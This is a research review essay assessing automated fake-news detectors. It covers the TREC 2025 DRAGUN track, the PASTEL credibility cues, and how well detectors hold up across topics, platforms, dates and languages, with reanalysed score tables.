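The next year's contest was called DRAGUN. For each of 30 articles, systems wrote ten questions and a 250-word report on what readers should know to judge the article's trustworthiness. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* that assessors could spend several hours researching an article before writing their own questions and answers, which then served as the marking scheme.

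An example in the assessors' guidelines shows why the organisers didn't ask for a verdict of true or false. An opinion piece says that wildfires in Canada have been declining since 1980. There are fewer fires, but they burn a larger area, and the writer has financial ties to oil companies. A reader needs to know all of this, and a single label can't convey it.

Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web, wrote the best questions, scoring 0.354 out of 1, though its lead over the next four systems was not statistically significant. ChatGPT 5 Pro's version of Deep Research scored 0.231. Newer products may do better. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*, also found that the best questions from all systems combined would have scored highly on most articles. Together, the systems' questions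 covered most of what the assessors wanted to know, but no single system did so reliably.

The best report came from the organisers' own starter system, which used GPT-4.1 and scored 0.230. It repeatedly wrote queries, retrieved passages and assessed the evidence, and it decided automatically when it had enough to stop. Reports could not score near 1 because they had to be short and could cite only a fixed collection of pages, while the assessors had searched the live web.

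Zhang, Smucker and Clarke conclude that the main problem is focus, since the reports rarely contradicted the assessors' answers. That is broadly right, but the contradiction rate (0.8 percent) is low partly because the reports didn't address 86.4 percent of the answers. They contradicted about 6 percent of the answers they did address. The assessors also didn't check the reports' other statements, or whether the cited passages supported them.

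One entry, *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), provides another example of a circular test. Its system reordered search results partly by how trustworthy their websites were, so the trustworthiness of its results was almost certain to improve, as the paper found. The assessors' marking was a more independent test, and the system's reports scored 0.078 on it.

The marking scheme has the same problem to a lesser degree. For an article in *The Verge*, one expected answer was that the site has "high credibility", citing Media Bias/Fact Check. A report could earn marks for repeating that rating even if the article was inaccurate.

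### Stories that nobody else has yet

These contests are a poor test of how systems handle fresh news. The articles in the 2025 contest dated from 2019 to 2021, so a system could use coverage published long after the story broke, and the models may have learned about the events in training. LiveFact comes closer because its claims concern recent events. Models did much better on it with later pages than with earlier ones. But the researchers supplied the pages, so LiveFact measured how well models read evidence rather than how well they find it.

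A lack of coverage is only weak evidence that a story is false soon after it is published. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one story in ten is false. Ten minutes after publication, 99 percent of false stories and 95 percent of true ones have no confirmation. Finding none multiplies the odds of falsehood by 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04, which leaves the probability at about 10 percent. A day later, 90 percent of false stories and 20 percent of true ones still have no confirmation. Finding none then multiplies the original odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability to 33 percent.

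A detector should therefore account for a story's age and subject. National newspapers would quickly follow up a report that a president had resigned, but they might never repeat a true story about a village school. And by definition, no other outlet has confirmed an investigative reporter's exclusive.

Several outlets can also report a claim without independently confirming it. News sites often reprint or rewrite the same agency report, so ten matching stories may have a single origin. A program can catch verbatim copies by comparing their wording, but rewritten copies are harder to catch because the program has to work out where each one got its facts. Even the skilled fact-checker in the table found less independent evidence than it may seem. SourceWatch had quoted the *New York Times* reporter, and the radio story she checked was the source of that quotation. The story confirmed that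 he had said it but gave no independent evidence that it was true.

People with something to hide can create the other pages that a reader would check. For example, a reader who checked minimumwage.com against the institute behind it would have found two sources with the same owner. When one of the historians searched for the site's name, every result on the first page came from the organisation she was investigating. A program that only counted pages in agreement would be easy to fool, especially now that a language model can write dozens of them in minutes.

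The natural defence is to give more weight to pages from sites with long, good records. But this brings back the problems of relying on a publisher's record, including unfairness to new outlets. The weighted check would still be much harder to defeat than a style cue, because a deceiver would need to get a false story into several established outlets that do their own reporting.

PASTEL avoided all this work, because Llama 2 answered its question about coverage in other outlets from the article's title and text alone. Later confirmation by other newspapers could not affect the answer, because the model's input would be the same. The answer was still associated with veracity, perhaps because the model was more likely to answer yes when a story sounded unlikely or sensational. It is a usable content cue, but it should not count as confirmation. DRAGUN's organisers told participants that even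 a question about whether other sources corroborate an article was "overly general". They wanted questions about particular people, claims and publishers, which a search is more likely to answer.

### When more evidence makes readers worse

A program that finds other sources can show them to the reader instead of giving a verdict. In *Fake News and True News Assessment*, Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran online experiments to test how this affects people's judgement. Some participants saw a summary from a fact-checking site with its final rating removed, and others saw raw search results for the claim.

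The fact-checkers' summaries improved readers' accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, according to a digest of the research by the Smith School of Business. They helped with both true and false claims, whether or not the claim suited the reader's politics. In another experiment, evidence that bore directly on the claim helped, but evidence that was irrelevant, or merely on the same topic, could make people worse at recognising true claims.

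Weak evidence seems to do harm by shifting readers' belief in claims generally, whether they are true or false. If a handful of loosely related pages makes every claim seem more doubtful, readers will reject more true claims as well as more false ones. When the researchers first prompted people to think about truth and lies, raw search results worked nearly as well as the summaries, so some of the harm may be avoidable.

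An automated search would probably achieve less than this gain of 6 to 7 points on a new story, because fact-checkers had already investigated those claims and the summaries contained nearly everything except the answer. A search system has to find the evidence itself, and a model that overrates pages, as Llama 3.1 8B did, would show readers material that is only related to the claim, which can mislead them. When a program finds only such material, it would do better to report that it found no useful evidence.

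## Do the cues still work on new topics, platforms and dates?

A detector is most useful on stories that fact-checkers haven't reached, and those stories often differ from the ones it learned from. Most published scores are weak evidence of how well a detector handles such stories, because researchers usually train it on a random part of a dataset and test it on the rest, which tends to cover the same topics, platforms and dates.

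Suppose a developer trains a detector on English health articles from 2017, some of which claim that a kitchen spice cures diabetes. New material could differ from these articles in four ways.

| What changes | How a cue can fail | Why a random split hides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | "Cure" may mark false health stories but is no help with election news | Every topic appears in both parts |
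| Platform or text length | "Cites no study" fits nearly every 30-word post, true or false | Both parts contain the same kinds of text |
| Time | A name that appears mainly in hoaxes one year may appear in ordinary reports the next | The detector trains on stories from the same weeks as the test stories, or from later ones |
| Language or country | Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters | Neither part contains any other language |

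A random split can also put one version of a hoax, such as a false health story about a spice, in the training data and another version in the test data. The detector may then identify the second version by its subject, yet appear to have learned what false health news looks like in general. A proper test keeps a whole topic, platform, period or language out of the training data.

In practice, a detector tested on a new dataset usually faces several changes at once. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, compared 12 methods on 10 English datasets. Moving from one dataset to another could change the subject, date, text length, publishers and labelling rule together. Two of the datasets, for example, label satire as real news. A drop in accuracy between datasets therefore shows that a detector is fragile,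 but doesn't show which change caused the drop.

### Losses between the first datasets

An early warning came from *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, whose authors trained a classifier on each of their two datasets and tested it on the other. The 2017 preprint gives these accuracies:

| Features | Celebrity, trained on Celebrity | Celebrity, trained on FakeNewsAMT | FakeNewsAMT, trained on FakeNewsAMT | FakeNewsAMT, trained on Celebrity |
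| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Word categories and punctuation | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Everything together | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The classifier trained on FakeNewsAMT with all features labeled almost every celebrity article true. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues suggest that deception has different linguistic properties in the two kinds of news, but text length may be a simpler explanation. True items in FakeNewsAMT averaged 139 words and false ones 132, while even the false celebrity articles averaged 399. Several readability features are raw counts of words, characters or syllables, so a classifier that had linked length with truth would have labeled nearly every celebrity article true. Word categories, which are measured as shares of the text, lost less accuracy.

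The researchers also trained on five of the six subjects in FakeNewsAMT and tested on the sixth. With all features, accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85, no worse than the 0.74 they got with the subjects mixed. A new topic therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy when journalists still wrote the true items and paid workers still wrote the false ones. With readability features alone, accuracy varied much more, with 0.91 on politics and 0.51 on sport, though each subject had only 80 items.

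Later methods transferred only slightly better between the two datasets. *SGG* reports that the original classifier was 52 percent accurate when trained on FakeNewsAMT and tested on Celebrity, and 65 percent accurate in the other direction. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) reached 54.3 and 68.5 percent, and *SGG* reached 56 and 70 percent.

In *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection* (2019), Janicka, Pszona and Wawer tested 279 features, mostly of style, grammar and readability, on four collections of news. The largest, which they call Kaggle, was labeled using a list of unreliable websites. One classifier trained on Kaggle was 98 percent accurate on held-out Kaggle articles but only 48 percent accurate on FakeNewsAMT. It was 35 percent accurate on a balanced set of 182 stories, in which the false ones had done well on Facebook. Guessing would get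 about 50 percent of that set right, so some cues that marked false articles in Kaggle must have marked true ones there.

The same classifier had a higher accuracy, 63 percent, on LIAR, a collection of short political statements. A program that called every statement false would have done about as well, because about 63 percent of the statements that Janicka and colleagues took from LIAR were false.

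Their histograms suggest why the Kaggle cues didn't transfer. True Kaggle articles were easier to read than false ones and used more past-tense verbs and more concrete verbs. None of these patterns appeared in the other three collections.

### Features chosen to ignore the topic

Leaving out the words that identify a topic might help a detector work on new topics. In *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019), Castelo, Almeida and colleagues did this by using about 140 to 150 linguistic features: readability measures, word categories and counts of parts of speech. They added features from the web page's code, such as the number of advertisements, images and links, and whether the page named an author. The idea for these added features came from looking at fake news pages, which often had many advertisements and a cluttered layout.

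They compared their method with the one by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, which also uses individual words and word pairs. In one test, they trained on celebrity news and tested on news about the 2016 American election. In the other, they did the reverse. The ranges cover three types of classifier.

| Training → test | With individual words | Topic-agnostic features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity → election | 0.56–0.59 | 0.64–0.70 |
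| Election → celebrity | 0.51–0.59 | 0.60–0.63 |

Leaving out individual words clearly helped, but much of the loss between datasets remained. Within a single dataset, topic-agnostic features had reached 0.86 on election news and 0.78 on celebrity news. These features weren't entirely free of topic, because their word categories included health, sex and family.

### Articles and short posts

A short post gives a detector less information than an article, and many cues for articles have no equivalent in a post. Dell'Oglio and colleagues grouped their datasets into six collections of articles and four of short statements, social media posts or texts of mixed length. They conclude that detectors do consistently better when trained and tested on the same kind of text, and that detectors trained on articles transfer better to short texts than detectors trained on short texts do to articles.

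Their scores don't support this very well. The table averages their results for DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT that did best of the fine-tuned models when trained and tested on the same dataset. The averages exclude tests on the dataset used for training.

| Training data | F1 on articles | F1 on short or mixed texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Short or mixed texts | 0.55 | 0.52 |

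Detectors trained on short or mixed texts did slightly better on articles than on other short or mixed texts. They also did slightly better on articles than detectors trained on articles did on short or mixed texts. All four averages are too close to guessing to show much about the effect of length, and two of the four "short" datasets also contain articles.

A cleaner test would measure each cue in the same stories, with the same labels, written both as full articles and as short posts. None of these studies did that. There is no direct evidence that a list of human cues such as PASTEL's, which covers titles, experts and documents, works on short posts.

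### Later years and other languages

Detectors can lose accuracy as news changes, which researchers call temporal concept drift. One part of this is feature drift, in which a feature the detector uses becomes more or less common, or its association with falsehood changes. Leite and colleagues cite Silva and Almeida's *How concept drift can impair the classification of fake news* (2021) and a 2023 study of feature drift as evidence that developers need to keep making new datasets.

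The usual test is a chronological split, in which a detector is trained on older stories and tested on newer ones. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) applies such tests to detectors that combine a rumour's text with its context. It argues that change over time mainly affects the text, because new rumours bring new topics.

Castelo and colleagues collected 14,240 political news pages from 2013 to 2018, trained a classifier on each year and tested it on the other five. Classifiers using topic-agnostic features beat the comparison method for every training year. In the word clouds for each year, "Hillary" and "Clinton" were prominent in 2016 and faded in 2017, when "Russia" and "FBI" appeared. Such changes in vocabulary made the task harder for the comparison method.

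This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. The researchers labelled pages by publisher and sampled the same sites across the years, so a classifier could recognise a site's layout from one year to the next. They also chose the features using pages from all six years. Their averages mix tests on later years with tests on earlier ones, so they don't show whether accuracy falls as the gap between training and test years grows.

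There is no direct evidence on whether human cues keep working over time. Leite and colleagues didn't separate training and test articles by date, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues didn't take dates into account either. A useful study would track how well individual cues, such as missing citations or sensational titles, work on fact-checked stories from several years and a changing set of publishers. It would need to include recent years, because language models have made careful prose and plausible references much easier to produce.

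Tests across languages are missing too. All of PASTEL's datasets are in English, as are the ten that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, had propaganda articles in nine languages and mainstream articles in French and English, but tested their detector only on the English ones. A language model can answer PASTEL's questions about articles in many languages, but a yes might not mean the same thing in all of them, because newspapers in different countries have different habits of naming sources and mixing news with opinion.

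### PASTEL between datasets

The strongest evidence that human cues still work on a new dataset comes from PASTEL, which combines a language model's answers to 19 questions about credibility. Leite and colleagues fitted it to each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. They did the same with RoBERTa, fine-tuning it on labelled articles. Each cell gives RoBERTa's macro F1 first and PASTEL's second. Italics mark scores from training and testing on the same dataset.

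| Fitted to | Tested on PolitiFact | Tested on GossipCop | Tested on FakeNewsAMT | Tested on Celebrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | *0.93 / 0.77* | 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.80 |
| GossipCop | 0.45 / 0.69 | *0.80 / 0.69* | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| FakeNewsAMT | 0.40 / 0.67 | 0.21 / 0.67 | *0.97 / 0.82* | 0.37 / 0.78 |
| Celebrity | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.52 / 0.78 | *0.87 / 0.81* |

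Leite and colleagues report that PASTEL averaged 0.75 on new datasets and RoBERTa 0.46, a 63 percent advantage for PASTEL. The twelve cross-dataset scores actually average 0.74 and 0.47, a 57 percent advantage. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with either set of averages RoBERTa lost nearly half its score on new datasets and PASTEL lost very little.

RoBERTa did well when the subject stayed the same and the publishers were similar. When trained on one celebrity dataset and tested on the other, it scored 0.69 and 0.74, close to PASTEL's scores. Its worst scores look like those of a program that gives almost every article the same answer. Such a program would get 0.33 on Celebrity, where RoBERTa got 0.34 after training on PolitiFact. RoBERTa may still have usually ranked false articles as more suspect than true ones. If so, a developer could have recovered some accuracy by using a few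 labelled articles from the new dataset to choose a new cut-off.

PASTEL also transferred much less between datasets. It reused only the weights for combining its language model's answers, and it estimates those weights from unlabelled articles. The language model itself was not trained for this task on any of the four datasets, and it answered the same questions about every article. A developer facing a new topic could refit the weights once she had enough articles on it.

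### How much of the gain comes from the cues?

PASTEL uses Llama 2, which is hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa, so some of PASTEL's advantage should come from the model rather than the list of cues. The scores allow a rough estimate of how much comes from each.

| Method | Mean macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, trained on a different dataset | 0.47 |
| Llama 2, direct verdict | 0.57 |
| Llama 2, verdict after seeing its 19 answers | 0.62 |
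| PASTEL, fitted to a different dataset | 0.74 |

Asking a language model directly for a verdict requires no training, so the result can't suffer from training on the wrong dataset. Switching from RoBERTa to this method accounts for 10 of the 27 points between RoBERTa and PASTEL. The other 17 come from asking the model about the cues and combining its answers statistically.

Even those 17 points may not all be due to the cues. When a model answers 19 questions, its random errors can cancel out, much as they do when several judges' ratings are averaged. To measure this effect, a researcher could ask Llama 2 in 19 different wordings whether the article is false and combine the answers in the same way. If the score stayed near 0.57, the gain would be due to the content of PASTEL's questions. Leite and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

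They also never tested the logistic regression between datasets, which would have been useful. It learned its weights from labelled articles and did about as well as PASTEL within datasets. If it still did well between datasets, that would be good evidence that the cues themselves transfer. If its performance collapsed like RoBERTa's, PASTEL's robustness would owe more to being trained without labels.

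The result also depends on Llama 2's poor direct verdicts, especially its 0.45 on Celebrity. Dell'Oglio and colleagues asked three other language models for verdicts without listing cues. In one set of tests, these models scored between 0.73 and 0.86 on Celebrity, where PASTEL averaged 0.80 with weights from other datasets. On a version of PolitiFact, they scored between 0.54 and 0.79, against PASTEL's 0.70. The PolitiFact range is rough, because one model scored 0.54 in this set and 0.75 in another test, with no training in between. On celebrity news, though, a newer model asked a single question seems able to match Llama 2's performance with 19 questions.

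These articles, or fact-checks of them, may also have been in the language models' training data, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this. It is less of a risk for the false items in FakeNewsAMT, which never ran as news, but the dataset's true items came from major news sites.

Prior exposure to the test articles probably doesn't explain most of PASTEL's gain over asking Llama 2 for a direct verdict, since both methods use Llama 2. If the model had memorized which celebrity stories were false, it should have scored better than 0.45 when asked directly. But memorized text could have helped it answer some of PASTEL's questions, such as whether other outlets had reported a story. Exposure is more likely to have skewed the comparison with RoBERTa, because Llama 2 was trained on far more text. Testing PASTEL and RoBERTa on articles published after Llama 2's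 training ended would largely avoid this problem.

### Which cues hold across topics

Leite and colleagues also tested whether each signal was associated with veracity in each dataset. They treated PolitiFact and FakeNewsAMT as political and the other two as entertainment.

| Where the association was significant | Signals |
| --- | --- |
| All four datasets | Cites no studies or documents; title stresses something different from the text; presents no evidence; sensationalism; cites no experts; not reported by other outlets; strongly positive or negative tone; clickbait title; low-credibility sources; spelling or grammar mistakes; openly unconfirmed claims; stereotypes |
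| Both entertainment datasets, but not both political ones | Claims about correlation and causation; personal opinions; capitals or repeated exclamation or question marks |
| Both political datasets, but not both entertainment ones | Polarising terms; bias |
| PolitiFact and GossipCop only | Insults or profanity |
| GossipCop only | Calls on readers to act |

The first six signals in the top row had the strongest associations on average. Four of them concern evidence and sources, which fits fact-checkers' advice. Shouting was less dependable. It worked for celebrity news, even though true stories there might also be expected to contain it, but not in both of the other datasets.

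The division into politics and entertainment is too simple, because only one of the six subjects in FakeNewsAMT is politics and another is entertainment. Its items are also short excerpts written to sound like journalism, which leaves little room for capitals or personal opinions. A signal that failed on FakeNewsAMT may have failed because of this format.

Statistical significance also depends on the size of a dataset. GossipCop has 17,520 articles in this study, while the others have between 480 and 691, so a difference too small to matter in practice could be statistically significant only in GossipCop. Calls to act may be an example, since they appeared in only 4 percent of the false articles that PASTEL caught.

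A signal that suits a topic doesn't always help a detector on that topic. Polarising language was associated with falsehood in both political datasets, yet PASTEL's score on PolitiFact rose by 2 percent when that signal was removed. Removing the question about misleading titles, by contrast, lowered the score by an average of 1.6 percent on the political datasets and raised it by 0.2 percent on the entertainment ones. A developer could choose a separate list of signals for each topic, but would need labelled articles to do so, which gives up part of PASTEL's advantage.

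### Genre, persuasion and new sources

Faye and colleagues tested whether human-defined concepts can make a detector more robust to new sources. They used 3,219 English articles from propaganda outlets and 1,004 from mainstream newspapers, mostly about the war in Ukraine. Earlier detectors had been up to 99.7 percent accurate on this material when it was split at random into training and test sets, a figure the researchers rightly found suspicious.

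Their detector is "neurosymbolic", meaning it combines learned numbers with named concepts. It represents an article's vocabulary with 300 numbers and adds 35 more: three for genre (reporting, opinion or satire), nine for topic, and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. The added features come from existing classifiers, which make mistakes. The browser tool for journalists had particular trouble with persuasion techniques.

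The researchers compared a random split with three harder ones, in which the test articles came from new sources, sources with a different political leaning, or sources with a different credibility rating. They report that adding the concepts raised accuracy by an average of 27 points and F1 by 42 points over text alone.

Those averages are misleading. The text-only version got exactly the scores it would have got by labeling every article propaganda in two of the four tests and every article reliable in the other two. The version with added concepts looks far better mainly because it never labeled every article reliable. Its accuracy never exceeded the 79 percent it would have got by always answering "propaganda".

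The published scores all fit a test set of 73 articles, 58 of them propaganda and 15 reliable. If that is right, the combined detector recognised this many of the reliable articles:

| Split | Reliable articles recognised |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 1 of 15 |
| New sources | 1 of 15 |
| Different political leaning | 2 of 15 |
| Different credibility | 8 of 15 |

Only the last result suggests that the detector could tell the two kinds of article apart, and it comes from very few articles. The text-only version may simply have trained badly. A basic word-frequency classifier had been 98.5 percent accurate on the same English corpus with a random split, so the wording there was enough to separate the two groups.

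### Modelling the people who share a story

*Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) added information about readers. A language model first describes each article's style, sentiment, structure, logical consistency and source credibility, a list based on what human fact-checkers look for. It then builds a profile of each user by predicting which stories the user would repost, comparing the predictions with the user's real reposts and revising the profile where it was wrong. The system also predicts further reposts and writes comments in the user's style as extra data. A second component looks for patterns that the training topics share.

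The researchers trained the system, DAUD, on two of three topics and tested it on the third. For each test topic, the table compares DAUD's F1 score with that of the best competing method, and with DAUD's own score when its training included labelled articles on that topic.

| Test topic | Best competitor, new topic | DAUD, new topic | DAUD, familiar topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 75.9 | 78.0 | 96.5 |
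| Entertainment | 71.7 | 73.3 | 89.1 |
| COVID-19 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 92.3 |

DAUD's improvement over other methods is small compared with the 16 to 19 points it lost on a new topic. Removing the language model's descriptions, profiles and invented reposts lowered performance by 4 to 7 percent, and removing the component that detects shared patterns lowered it by 9 to 10 percent. Yang and colleagues didn't remove the five fact-checking cues on their own, so how much those cues contributed to the improvement is unknown. DAUD also requires that people have already shared a story and that some of the same users are active on both old and new topics.

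### Human cues against other remedies

Several other methods try to make detectors more robust without new human cues. *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* found that keeping only selected linguistic features improved results across datasets by 4 percent on average. Subspace alignment, which adjusts the features of one dataset to resemble those of another, improved them by up to 3 percent.

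Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained detectors on nine datasets and tested them on the tenth. DeBERTa averaged 0.60 in this test, compared with 0.83 when trained and tested on the same dataset. MERMAID, which combines several specialised networks and is built for new domains, averaged 0.63. Qwen3-32B, a general language model, averaged 0.73 without any labelled examples.

These gains come from different tests and measures, so only large differences between them mean much.

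| Change to the detector | Gain on new material | Does it add human-defined cues? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic-agnostic features in place of individual words (Castelo and colleagues) | 4 to 11 points of accuracy | Yes, with page layout |
| A selection of linguistic features (*Towards universal methods for fake news detection*) | 4 percent | No, it selects among existing ones |
| MERMAID in place of DeBERTa (Dell'Oglio and colleagues) | 4 points of F1 | No |
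| DAUD in place of the best competitor (Yang and colleagues) | 2 points of F1 | Partly |
| Genre, topic and persuasion techniques (Faye and colleagues) | No gain in accuracy over a constant answer | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B's direct verdict in place of DeBERTa (Dell'Oglio and colleagues) | 14 points of F1 | No |
| PASTEL in place of Llama 2's direct verdict (Leite and colleagues) | 17 points of macro F1 | Yes |

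The two largest gains both depend on a general language model, one from using such a model without any list of cues and the other from giving a weak model a list. None of these studies tested a strong model with the list on new topics, so the 17 points can't simply be added to the 14. If a newer model already considers missing evidence and misleading titles when it gives a verdict, asking about them separately may add much less.
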